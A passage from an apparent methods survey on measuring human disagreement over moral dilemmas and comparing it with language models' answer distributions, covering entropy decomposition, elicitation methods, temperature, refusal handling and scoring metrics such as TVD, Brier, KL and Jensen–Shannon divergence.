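These figures are enough to estimate both parts of the entropy if we treat each person's two answers as independent and count an inconsistent person as half a vote for each side.

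| Scenario | Total entropy | Within a person | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial achievement gaps | 0.993 | 0.53–0.63 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Resignation letter | 0.955 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.62–0.72 |

Both scenarios are highly contested as measured by total entropy. But more than half of the entropy in the achievement gaps scenario comes from people who might answer differently if asked again, while at least 65% of the entropy in the resignation letter scenario comes from stable differences between people.

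Mitic and colleagues interpret an inconsistent answer as a sign that the person was nearly indifferent, and they support this with response times. Across the ten scenarios, the rate of inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the median response time (p = 0.002). Individuals also took an average of 9.0 seconds longer on the scenarios where they were inconsistent, and 67% of those who gave both consistent and inconsistent answers were slower on the inconsistent ones.

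This is good evidence against careless clicking as the main cause, since careless people tend to be fast. It is weaker evidence for indifference, because a long or confusing text could both slow people down and make their answers less stable. The comparison within individuals doesn't rule this out, since the same scenarios may confuse everybody. The order of the options could also matter. If people were undecided, those who changed their answer should have picked the first-listed option both times about as often as the second-listed option both times. A clear imbalance would point to position bias.

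Consistent people did not seem to apply a fixed ranking of the five values. Among the 504 who were consistent on all ten scenarios, only 22.6% made choices that fit any single ranking, compared with 11.7% expected by chance. Someone can have a stable view on each scenario without having a general view on honesty versus equity, so the entropy has to be split separately for each scenario.

### Indifference and conflict

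People who take a long time to decide may not be indifferent at all. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal account of two ways to be undecided. In their model, a person has several priorities, such as keeping a promise to a dead friend and being kind to her daughter, and each has a weight. Adding up the weighted reasons for each option gives two scores, $s^+$ for one option and $s^-$ for the other. Two quantities then determine the person's state of mind:

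$$r = s^+ + s^-, \qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^- .$$

The valence $r$ is how much is at stake overall, and the decisiveness $\kappa$ is how far the reasons favour one side. If $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is high enough but $|\kappa|$ is less than a fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of $r$, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, the person has a real preference. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a choice between a runaway trolley hitting a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and conflict with a choice between it hitting your mother or a thousand strangers.

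Here are three invented people facing the diaries scenario, with both thresholds at 0.25:

| Person | Reasons to burn | Reasons to hand over | $r$ | $\kappa$ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 | prefers burning |
| Ben | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.02 | conflict |
| Cleo | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | indifference |

Ben finds the choice agonising and Cleo hardly cares, but a forced choice hides this difference. The usual model of pairwise choices depends only on the difference between the two options' scores. With the noise level that Flanigan and Si use in their simulations, it predicts that Ben and Cleo will each burn the diaries with probability 0.55. A population made up entirely of people like Ben would therefore split 55/45, and so would one of people like Cleo.

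Repeating a question reveals indecision only if undecided people choose at random. Flanigan and Si also consider people who fall back on their most important priority, or who favour whichever person is most like themselves. If Ben always breaks the tie in favour of his promise to his friend, he will give the same answer every time, and his conflict will look like a firm opinion. The entropy between people can therefore include some hidden indecision.

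There is some evidence that this kind of indecision is common. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen of the 20 showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs in at least two of the three choices. One participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs also included hedging and self-correction, which many people do when they think aloud, so some of the signs counted may not reflect real conflict.

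In simulations, letting people report indecision made it much easier to learn their priorities. The error in the estimated weights could range from 0 to 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 when the learning method used the undecided answers and 0.34 when it discarded them. It was 0.16 when people had to choose and did so exactly as the usual model predicts. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing. But the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si note that real people might use the option to avoid thinking.

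It still matters for a benchmark whether people find a scenario agonising or boring. Based on the model, researchers can measure this by asking respondents, after they choose, to rate the strength of the reasons for each option separately. Two high ratings indicate conflict and two low ratings indicate indifference, even in people who would give the same answer every time.

### Unclear wording

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) measured how much of people's disagreement they could predict from the text alone. They used three datasets in which annotators marked the moral concerns or values that a text expresses, and they predicted the entropy of the annotations from features such as length, emotional tone and irony. These features explained about 18% of the variation in entropy for tweets, 10% for Reddit posts and 3% for arguments. Text complexity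 was the strongest predictor in all three datasets, and more complex texts had higher entropy.

These numbers don't measure how much better writing would reduce entropy. Complex texts may be about harder subjects, and programs can't detect some unclear passages. Finding the values in a text is also a different task from choosing what to do. Falk and Lapesa suggest that the figure for the arguments was so low partly because they were better written and came with stricter instructions. That is a reason to expect less trouble from carefully edited scenarios.

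A clearer test is to show half the respondents the original diaries scenario and the other half a version that states whether the daughter knows of her mother's request. Lower entropy in the second group suggests that people who read the original made different assumptions about what the daughter knew. The added detail can also change the dilemma itself, so the researcher should first ask people what they assumed.

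### Disagreement between groups

The same identity works for groups. If $G$ is the group that each person belongs to, the entropy between people splits again:

$$H(Y) = I(Y;G) + I(Y;P \mid G) + H(Y \mid P) .$$

The three parts are disagreement between groups, disagreement between people in the same group, and variation within a person. In the earlier example of two countries with opposite views on the diaries, all the disagreement was between groups. If instead 90% of one group burn the diaries and 90% of another, equally large group hand them over, the combined answers still split evenly, so the total entropy is still 1 bit. Of that, 0.531 bits come from the difference between the groups and 0.469 bits from variation within them.

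Most group differences are smaller and explain little of the entropy. If 40% of younger people and 70% of older people burn the diaries, and the two groups are equally large, the overall split is 55/45, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. Age accounts for only 0.067 of those bits. The remaining 0.926 bits come from variation within the age groups, either between people or in the same person's answers.

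Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos asked a related question about polarisation, which they measured with nDFU, the index that detects separate peaks in a set of ratings. In their example, men and women rate a simulated comment for toxicity. The combined ratings have an nDFU of 0.62, but the women's ratings alone have an nDFU of 0.10 and the men's 0.37, so much of the polarisation comes from the difference between men and women.

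They then looked for polarisation that no grouping could explain. For each comment in four real datasets, they searched for the least polarised group of at least three annotators. If even that group was polarised, they called its remaining polarisation "inherent". They found no inherent polarisation in two datasets with roughly 70 to 120 annotators per item, but often found it in two datasets with only five or six.

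This measure is a weak test of whether groups cause disagreement. Among 70 annotators, it is almost always possible to find three who agree, whatever they have in common. In a two-option scenario, at least three of any five people must agree, so the measure would always be zero. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos attribute some of the inherent polarisation to small panels, which may not include the people who would form the relevant group.

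Their second method is more informative because it uses real groups. It compares the average polarisation inside a group with the average inside random groups of matching sizes:

$$\text{apunim} = \frac{\text{nDFU}_{\text{group}} - \text{nDFU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \text{nDFU}_{\text{random}}} .$$

By this formula, a negative score means members of the group agree with one another more than random annotators do, and a positive score means they agree less. (The paper's written explanation reverses the signs.) In one hate speech dataset, women scored −0.244 and men 0.091, so the women agreed with one another more than random annotators did, and the men slightly less.

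In Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's results, group membership seems to explain part of the polarisation, but that part is often small and varies from one dataset to another. Their conclusion that ethnicity and gender consistently cause polarisation seems too strong. The statistically significant scores in the two datasets with large panels all lie between −0.133 and 0.091. African American annotators scored −0.043 in one of these datasets and 0.091 in the other. The largest score in any dataset, 0.532 for transgender annotators, is based on 31 cases.

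They also warn against combining answers from different items before comparing groups. Suppose 80% of younger people and 20% of older people pick option A in one scenario, and the percentages are reversed in another. Group membership accounts for 0.278 bits in each scenario. If a researcher pools the answers to both, each group picks A half the time, and the effect of age disappears. Researchers should therefore split the entropy separately for each scenario and then average the results.

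### Removing careless answers

If a share $\varepsilon$ of answers to a two-option scenario are random clicks, the observed share of an option is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon/2$, where $p$ is the share among people who read the question. Solving for $p$ removes the noise, but the result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$:

| Assumed random clicks | Wallet split | Wallet entropy | Diaries entropy |
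|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95/5 | 0.286 | 0.993 |
| 6% | 97.9/2.1 | 0.149 | 0.992 |
| 10% | 100/0 | 0 | 0.991 |

Random clicks, like position effects, affect the wallet scenario far more than the diaries. Assuming a 6% rate of random clicks halves the scenario's entropy, and at an assumed 10%, random clicks account for all five answers that kept the money. The wallet answers alone can't establish the actual rate, so they can't show whether anyone in the population is dishonest.

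Noise models estimate this number from each person's answers to many items. Inoshita assumes that each annotator gives a sincere answer with probability $1-\varepsilon_a$ and otherwise picks a label at random. An algorithm alternates between estimating each annotator's error rate and estimating the true label shares for each text, until both estimates converge. On the emotion dataset described earlier, this method lowered the plug-in estimate of the smallest possible error rate from 0.258 to 0.197.

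Inoshita deliberately kept the noise model simple. Random picks could be spread evenly over the labels or follow the labels' overall frequencies, but the model did not include each annotator's own tendency to confuse particular labels. A more flexible model could have fit real ambiguity as individual annotators' mistakes. Inoshita also used the corrected figure only as the low end of a range, which is sensible given how much the wallet example changes.

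A greater danger is mistaking people with unusual views for people who make many errors. Suppose ten of 100 respondents belong to a religious community that disagrees with everyone else on three scenarios out of ten. A rule that removes anyone who differs from the majority on more than a quarter of the scenarios would remove all ten people. On a scenario where they were the only dissenters, entropy would drop from 0.469 bits to 0, and a model that predicted unanimity would get a perfect score.

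*NUTMEG* (2025), a model by Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, separates disagreement from noise by estimating a separate answer for each group along with each annotator's reliability. In tests, older models remained accurate about the majority's answers but became worse at recovering a minority's answers as the minority disagreed more often. *NUTMEG* recovered both, even with different amounts of careless answering.

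The model works by assuming that people in the same group share one view, so it still treats a dissenter within a group as unreliable. The researcher also has to know the groups in advance. The five people who kept the money may have nothing else in common, and the model would probably count them as mistaken. It is better suited to finding what each group thinks than to measuring entropy within a group.

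A safer approach is to judge carelessness by signs that don't depend on which option a person chose, such as failed attention checks, impossibly fast answers and inconsistent answers to repeated questions. Someone with a firm minority view will give the same unpopular answer twice, while someone who clicks at random will change about half of their answers. Mitic and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks, took an extremely short or long time, or were inconsistent on all ten scenarios. The last rule catches people who always choose the option in the same position, but it misses almost all random clickers, who have only about a 0.1% chance of being inconsistent on all ten.

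A stricter rule, requiring at least eight consistent answers out of ten, would exclude about 95% of random clickers. It would also exclude about a quarter of attentive people who change their answer 18% of the time, which is close to the average across the ten scenarios. Many of those people are undecided rather than careless, so removing them would make the population look more certain than it is. A benchmark that uses such a rule should report each scenario's entropy with and without the excluded people.

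## Obtaining the model's distribution over the same options

A researcher can obtain two distributions from a model. The first, the model's own choices, is how often it picks each option when it has to decide for itself. The second, its forecast of people, is the percentages it gives when asked how a group of people would answer.

In the diaries scenario, a model might choose to burn the diaries in all 60 runs, yet predict that 55% of people would burn them and 45% would hand them over. Its own choices have an entropy of 0 bits, and its forecast has an entropy of 0.993 bits. These results are consistent, because a person with firm views can also know that many others disagree.

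A model's own choices show what advice users get and how much it varies. If a million people brought this model the same problem, it would give all of them the same advice. Its forecast of human answers shows whether it has learned how people's answers are split, which matters if the model is meant to warn users that a question is contested or to replace a survey. The forecast should be for a named population, the same one that supplied the human answers.

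*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* gives some evidence that judging confidence in one's own answers and predicting human disagreement are separate abilities. It cites work in which training for long reasoning improved models' confidence in their own answers, but in its own tests, models trained this way were worse at predicting how people split on the most divisive items.

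Small changes to a prompt can switch from one quantity to another. Suppose a model knows that 70% of people say nothing in the expenses scenario:

| Question to the model | Correct behaviour over many runs | Entropy of its picks |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do? | depends on the model's own view | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Which answer would most people give? | "say nothing" every time | 0 |
| One person from this group answered. Which option did they pick? | "say nothing" in 70% of runs | 0.881 |
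| What percentage of this group would pick each option? | "70% and 30%" every time | no picks; the stated shares give 0.881 |

### Probabilities of the option tokens

The first method, described earlier, divides the probability of each answer letter by the total probability of all the letters. Before dividing, the researcher adds the probabilities of tokens that mean the same option, such as "A" with and without a space before it.

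Reading the model's token probabilities takes one call per prompt, but it requires the model's weights or a service that returns those probabilities. Commercial services have often restricted them. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) could get only the five most likely tokens from OpenAI's service. With ten options, such a list gives at least five of them zero probability, so the measured entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits, while the maximum for ten options is 3.32.

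The typical failure is that the model doesn't start its answer with a letter. If an instruction-tuned model is about to write "This is a difficult choice", A and B might have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.03, gives a 67/33 split that looks reasonable but is based on only 3% of the model's probability. Researchers should therefore also report this sum. Hu and colleagues checked it for their base models and found values as high as 0.98, even for a model with half a billion parameters.

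When a model reasons at length before answering, its reasoning has usually settled on one option by the time it reaches the answer letter. The probabilities of the answer letters therefore reflect only that chain of reasoning, and another run might favor the other option.

### Repeated sampling

The second method is to ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. It works with any model that returns text, including reasoning models, but the cost grows with the number of samples. Researchers also have to match each response to one of the options. Sauter and Schirmer used matching rules first, then a second language model for the answers the rules couldn't classify.

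Taking too few samples from a model biases the entropy estimate downward, as having too few human respondents does. With ten samples and two options, the plug-in estimate is about 0.07 bits too low on average. Lee and colleagues used 100 samples in some of their tests to match the 100 human votes per item in ChaosNLI, which gives the model and human estimates about the same bias when their entropies are similar.

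Misclassified answers, by contrast, raise the measured entropy. If a model always returns the wallet but 5% of its answers are assigned to the wrong option, its measured entropy rises from 0 to 0.286 bits, the same as the human entropy for that scenario.

### Percentages stated in words

The third method is to ask the model for the percentages directly. Hu and colleagues told each instruction-tuned model to estimate what percentage of a described group would choose each option, using whole numbers that add up to 100 and a fixed format. They made one request at temperature 0, which makes the model's output as predictable as possible. If a program couldn't read the reply, they tried up to five more times at temperature 1. They rescaled any percentages that didn't add up to 100.

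Asking the model for percentages takes little compute and needs no special access, though the model must be able to follow the instructions, which rules out many base models. The main weakness is that stated percentages are no evidence about the model's own choices, because a model can state 55/45 and still burn the diaries every time. Asking "How likely would *you* be to burn them?" doesn't solve this, because the researcher would still have to check that self-report by sampling.

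### Which method comes closest to people

Hu and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated percentages on several instruction-tuned models, and stated percentages scored higher for every model. A SimBench score of 100 means an exact match with the human shares, and 0 means the model is no closer to them than an even split over the options. Many of the token-probability scores were far below zero.

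A model can get a negative score even if it always favours the most popular option. In the three running scenarios, a model that is certain of the majority answer each time differs from the human shares by 0.267 on average, compared with 0.233 for an even split, so it would score about −14. Token probabilities concentrated on one option after instruction tuning would produce the same result.

But the questions in the two prompts also differed. Both prompts described the model as a group of people with certain characteristics. For token probabilities, the model then had to pick one option, and for stated percentages, it had to estimate how the group would divide. The comparison therefore shows which combination of question and method predicts people better, but is weaker evidence about the methods themselves. The difference in prompts also complicates SimBench's comparisons of base and instruction-tuned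 models, because the base models got the token-probability prompt and the instruction-tuned models got the percentage prompt.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* has the same problem in its comparison of stated percentages with repeated sampling. For sampling, it prompted models for the most likely human label. A model that could predict the exact split should then give the same answer every time, so the prompt favoured low entropy. The comparison covers 120 settings, combining four model sizes, three kinds of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with or without examples. Stated percentages were closer to the human shares than sampling in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items with high disagreement. Sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label, with stated percentages ahead in only 28.3% of settings.

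Sampling did better in an older experiment. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 101 texts from each of three datasets, where annotators had judged whether messages were offensive or abusive. The table shows the average absolute entropy gap, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Items with full human agreement | Stated percentages | Sampling, temperature near 0 | Sampling, 0.8 | Sampling, 2 |
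|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAbuse | 86% | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| HS-Brexit | 69% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| MD-Agreement | 42% | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

Sampling did far better than asking the model for percentages where annotators mostly agreed, because the model usually gave the same answer each time, while its stated percentages were too spread out. This advantage nearly disappeared on the dataset with the most disagreement. Most items in ConvAbuse had only two or three annotators, who will often agree by chance, so the test probably favors any method that produces low entropy.

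The format of the options can matter as much as the method. In tests on part of ChaosNLI, Lee and colleagues found that when one 11-billion-parameter model answered with a number, token probabilities and sampling were equally far from the human shares, with a TVD of 0.277 for both. When the model answered with the name of the option, the TVD for sampling fell to 0.244. For an OpenAI model of that time, the same change raised the TVD for sampling from 0.313 to 0.364.

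Asking for percentages is the best starting point for getting a current instruction-tuned model to forecast human answers, provided that the test includes scenarios where people agree. Sampling is the safer way to measure the model's own choices, though token probabilities take less compute and can substitute for it if the model answers immediately with a letter.

### Averaging over question forms

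One prompt is rarely enough to measure a model's own choices. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models for verdicts on Reddit posts about personal conflicts. When they repeated the same prompt 15 times for each of 200 posts, GPT-4.1's verdicts had an average normalised entropy of only 0.043. Yet moving the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which sets a model's general behaviour, changed 39% of its verdicts on a set of 100 posts. Across all four models, this move changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. Repeating the original prompt produced about 8% disagreement.

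Scherrer and colleagues had already designed MoralChoice to deal with this by using three question forms. The model picks a letter, repeats the text of its chosen action, or says whether it prefers one action to the other. Each form appears with the two actions in both orders, which makes six prompts per scenario. In their 2026 version, Sauter and Schirmer sampled each prompt ten times at temperature 1, for 60 answers per scenario. They had 887 scenario texts, including variations, so each model had to give 53,220 answers.

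The researcher computes the share of each action $a$ separately for each prompt $z$ and then averages over the set of prompts $Z$:

$$\bar p(a) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{z \in Z} \hat p(a \mid z) .$$

This gives every prompt equal weight. Scherrer and colleagues point out that the analyst chooses the weights, and that this choice can change the result. Ideally the weights would reflect how users ask such questions, which nobody knows well.

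### A model that always picks the first option

Averaging over both orders turns position bias into entropy, as random ordering does with people. Suppose a model always picks the first option. It chooses to burn the diaries in all 30 runs where that option comes first and in none of the 30 where it comes second. The average is 50/50, an entropy of 1 bit, so the model looks completely undecided even though its answer to each prompt never varies.

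The way to detect this is to compute the entropy for each prompt before averaging. The table compares three invented models:

| Model | Burns, if listed first | Burns, if listed second | Average share | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leans towards the first option | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.993 | 0.596 | 0.397 |
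| Undecided in either order | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0 |

The second and third models both match the human split on the diaries exactly, but the second does so because two errors happen to cancel. Only the third matches it regardless of the order of the options.

The difference in the last column is the part of the entropy that comes from changing the prompt. It is the same decomposition as the one for people, with prompts in place of respondents:

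$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} H(p_z) + \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \mathrm{KL}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p) .$$

Scherrer and colleagues use the first term on the right to measure the model's uncertainty, and 1 minus the second term to measure its consistency across question forms. High uncertainty with high consistency indicates real indecision. When both are low, the model gives firm answers that depend on the question's form, and Scherrer and colleagues warn that such results are hard to interpret.

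Small samples exaggerate inconsistency across prompts, just as small groups of people exaggerate group differences. With six prompts and ten samples each, a perfectly consistent but undecided model will show a difference of about 0.06 bits by chance, so a difference of that size doesn't indicate a problem.

To find the cause of a larger difference, the researcher can first compare the two orders within each question form, then average over order and compare the forms. The first step also reveals a model that always answers "yes", since swapping the actions reverses what "yes" means.

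When the difference is large, a benchmark shouldn't treat the entropy of the average as the model's indecision. The entropy within prompts can't replace it, because that is zero for the model that always picks the first option, even though that model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say about the diaries. It is better to report both numbers and to repeat the comparison with people using only the scenarios where the model is consistent.

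### Temperature

Temperature controls how random a model's text is. It works like the temperature scaling described earlier, except that the researcher sets it during sampling. Suppose a model matches people exactly in the expenses scenario and answers with a single letter:

| Temperature | Share of "say nothing" | Measured entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 77% | 0.78 |
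| 1 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.97 |

Only sampling at temperature 1 draws from the model's own probabilities, so it is the natural default. At 0.4, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, this perfectly calibrated model would look much too certain. Their entropies can be used to compare models at the same setting, but not to compare models with people or with results at temperature 1. The effect is harder to predict for longer answers, because temperature affects every token, not just the final choice.

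Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that higher temperatures brought GPT-3.5 Turbo closer to people, but the table of entropy gaps shows more mixed results. Temperature 2 gave the smallest gap on the two datasets with more disagreement but doubled the gap on ConvAbuse, where annotators mostly agreed. Raising the temperature adds entropy to contested and uncontested items alike, so it can narrow the average gap without making the model better at distinguishing them. Temperature hardly affected the token probabilities, whose average distance from the human shares was the same to two decimal places at all three settings.

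A researcher who picks the temperature that best matches the human answers has fitted the model to those answers, and should test the result on other scenarios. If the aim is to describe a particular product, the researcher should use its usual temperature and report it. When the model is asked to state a percentage for each option, temperature 0 is reasonable because the percentages already show the spread. Repeating the request with different wordings is still worthwhile, to see how much the percentages change.

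### Refusals and unusable answers

Models sometimes fail to choose an option because they decline to judge, recommend both actions, or ignore the required format. In Sauter and Schirmer's study, this happened in less than 5% of replies for most of the 22 models, though Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model, was a clear exception.

How often models withhold a verdict depends heavily on the prompt. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the posts with no instruction to pick a verdict, 21% of the replies withheld one, compared with 2% or less under two structured prompts. Verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt in 55% of cases. Some of these differences are probably classification errors, because another language model had to sort the free-form replies into the five verdict categories, and two human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on only 66% of it.

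Studies differ in how they treat missing answers, which affects the entropy. For example, a model might choose to say nothing about the colleague's expenses in 50 of 60 runs of the same prompt and refuse to answer in the other ten.

| Treatment of the refusals | Resulting shares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 100/0 | 0 |
| Count that prompt as 50/50 | 91.7/8.3 | 0.41 |
| Count refusal as a third option | 83.3/0/16.7 | 0.65 |

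Pavlovic and Poesio leave out invalid answers, which assumes that those answers would have split like the valid ones. That is risky if a model refuses mainly when it leans towards an option that its training discourages. Scherrer and colleagues and Sauter and Schirmer also leave out individual invalid answers, but count a question form as 50/50 if it produced no valid answers. A model that refused every time would then have an entropy of 1 bit and appear to match people almost perfectly on the diaries.

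Counting refusal as an option makes sense only if people could also decline, and even then it mixes indecision with disagreement, as an "undecided" option does in a survey. The clearest approach is to compute entropy from the valid answers and report each scenario's refusal rate beside it, with unusable answers counted separately. An overall refusal rate of 5% could mean that the model refuses occasionally on every scenario, which would hardly matter, or that it always refuses on one scenario in 20. A scenario with no valid answers has no measurable entropy and should count as missing, and the number of missing scenarios should be reported next to the model's score.

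## Scoring the match between model and human answers

A score compares $p_k$, the share of people who pick option $k$ in a scenario, with $q_k$, the model's probability for that option. Common scores can differ on which of two models is closer to people, as two invented models illustrate. The 99/1 model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 in all three scenarios of the running example. The reversing model matches people exactly on the wallet and the diaries but swaps the shares for the expenses, giving "say nothing" 0.30 and "report it" 0.70.

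| Scenario | People | 99/1 model: entropy gap | 99/1 model: TVD | Reversing model: entropy gap | Reversing model: TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 95/5 | −0.206 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Expenses | 70/30 | −0.800 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Diaries | 55/45 | −0.912 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

In the expenses scenario, the reversing model matches the entropy of the human answers exactly. However, its total variation distance (TVD) from those answers is 0.40, meaning that 40 of every 100 people would have to change their answer for its prediction to be correct. A benchmark built on entropy therefore also needs a measure that depends on which option gets which share.

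Human data contain the same kind of reversal. *In the Eye of the Beholder* has 225 statements that the same five people judged twice, once against a text and once against a picture. Entropy was equal in both versions for 77 statements, but the answers were the same for only 28 of those. For another 27, everyone agreed on one answer for the text and a different one for the picture, so entropy was 0 both times while TVD was 1. For the remaining 22, the votes split in the same proportions both times, but the options received different shares. Five votes on three options can produce only five different entropies, so equal entropies would be rarer with 100 votes. But the two measures also differ on average. Mean entropy differed by only 0.07 between texts and pictures, while mean TVD was 0.48.

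### Entropy gap

The entropy gap on scenario $i$ is

$$\text{EntCE}_i = H(q_i) - H(p_i),$$

which is negative when the model is more decided than people are. Pavlovic subtracts in the other order, so anyone comparing papers should check the sign. Over $N$ scenarios there are two averages to report:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{EntCE}_i, \qquad \text{mean absolute gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\text{EntCE}_i| .$$

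The mean gap measures whether the model's answers are too lopsided or too evenly split overall. It can be zero even when the model is badly wrong on individual scenarios. Suppose a model's answers split 55/45 on returning the wallet, 70/30 on the expenses and 95/5 on burning the diaries. Its gaps are +0.706, 0 and −0.706, which average to 0, although its answers are far too evenly split on the wallet and far too lopsided on the diaries, the hardest choice. The mean absolute gap is 0.471.

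When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, the mean gap between model and human entropy went from −0.26 to +0.12, so its size fell by more than half. The mean absolute gap fell only from 0.30 to 0.21. Reporting only the mean gap would have overstated the improvement, because some of the positive and negative gaps cancelled out.

With the absolute gap, however, chance errors in the human entropies add up instead of cancelling. With 100 respondents, even a model that gives the population's exact shares for the expenses scenario would have an average absolute gap of about 0.045 bits. Neither version of the gap would show anything wrong with the reversing model.

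### Entropy correlation

Entropy correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of entropies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \bigl(H(q_i) - \bar H_q\bigr)\bigl(H(p_i) - \bar H_p\bigr)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(H(q_i) - \bar H_q\bigr)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \bigl(H(p_i) - \bar H_p\bigr)^2}},$$

where $\bar H_q$ and $\bar H_p$ are the averages over scenarios. It rewards a model for being less decided on the scenarios that divide people more. Kohli also tried a version that uses only the order of the entropies (Spearman's correlation), and it led to nearly the same conclusions.

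Correlation ignores the overall level of entropy. Consider a model that answers 98/2, 91/9 and 89/11:

| Scenario | Human entropy | Model entropy | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 0.286 | 0.141 | −0.145 |
| Expenses | 0.881 | 0.436 | −0.445 |
| Diaries | 0.993 | 0.500 | −0.493 |

The model's entropy is about half the human entropy in every scenario, yet the correlation between the two is 0.9998. A model with this nearly perfect score would still give a user an almost certain answer about the diaries. The model that mixed up the wallet and the diaries has the reverse problem, with a mean gap of 0 and a correlation of −0.73. A benchmark should therefore report both the gap and the correlation. For the 99/1 model, the correlation is undefined because the model's entropy never varies and the formula divides by zero.

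### Distances between the shares

Four measures compare $p$ and $q$ option by option. Total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |q_k - p_k| .$$

The TVD is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of options. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) reports a "Manhattan distance", which leaves out the ½ and is therefore twice the TVD.

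The Brier score against human shares, in the form that Kohli uses, squares the differences:

$$\text{Brier}(p,q) = \sum_{k} (q_k - p_k)^2 .$$

The sum of squared differences between the model and human answer distributions runs from 0 to 2. One error of 20 percentage points adds as much to this sum as four errors of 10 points, whereas it adds as much to the total variation distance (TVD) as two.

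Cross-entropy is the average surprise of people's answers under the model's probabilities, and it has two parts:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 q_k = H(p) + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k} .$$

Cross-entropy includes the human entropy $H(p)$, which no model can reduce. Even a perfect model has a cross-entropy of 0.286 on the wallet and 0.993 on the diaries, so cross-entropies from different sets of scenarios aren't comparable. Subtracting the human entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect model on every scenario. Cross-entropy and KL divergence rank models identically on the same scenarios.

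Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2} .$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 to 1. Unlike KL divergence, it stays the same if the human and model distributions are swapped. Many papers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, often under the same abbreviation. A divergence of 0.141 is a distance of 0.376, so confusing the two could make a model look far better or worse than it is.

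On the expenses scenario, the measures don't agree about which of the two invented models is closer to people:

| Measure | 99/1 model | Reversing model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute entropy gap | 0.800 | 0 | reversing |
| TVD | 0.29 | 0.40 | 99/1 |
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.320 | 99/1 |
| KL divergence (bits) | 1.122 | 0.489 | reversing |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0.141 | 0.119 | reversing |

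KL divergence penalizes the 99/1 model heavily because 30% of people gave an answer to which it assigned only 1% probability. TVD and the Brier score depend only on the sizes of the errors, which are larger for the reversing model. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that even good scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, and that more data won't resolve the disagreement. The choice of score therefore has to depend on what the model is for. An answer of 99/1 is probably the worse failure if the model is meant to warn users that a question is contested, but getting the majority backwards is worse if it is meant to replace a survey.

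The measures also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. For the 70/30 split, forecasts of 90/10 and 50/50 are both 20 points off, and both have a TVD of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.08. KL divergence is 0.222 for the overconfident forecast and 0.119 for the underconfident one. Cui and colleagues describe the Brier score as sensitive to overconfidence, but against known shares it penalizes large errors more heavily whether the forecast is overconfident or underconfident.

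KL divergence is fragile because it is sensitive to overconfidence. If a model gives an option zero probability and even one person picks it, the divergence is infinite. Zeros are common because stated percentages are whole numbers. The usual fix is to replace zeros with a small minimum, but the score then depends largely on the minimum chosen. A 100/0 forecast for the expenses scenario has a divergence of 1.12 bits with a minimum of 0.01 and 2.11 bits with a minimum of 0.001. Its TVD is about 0.30 in both cases.

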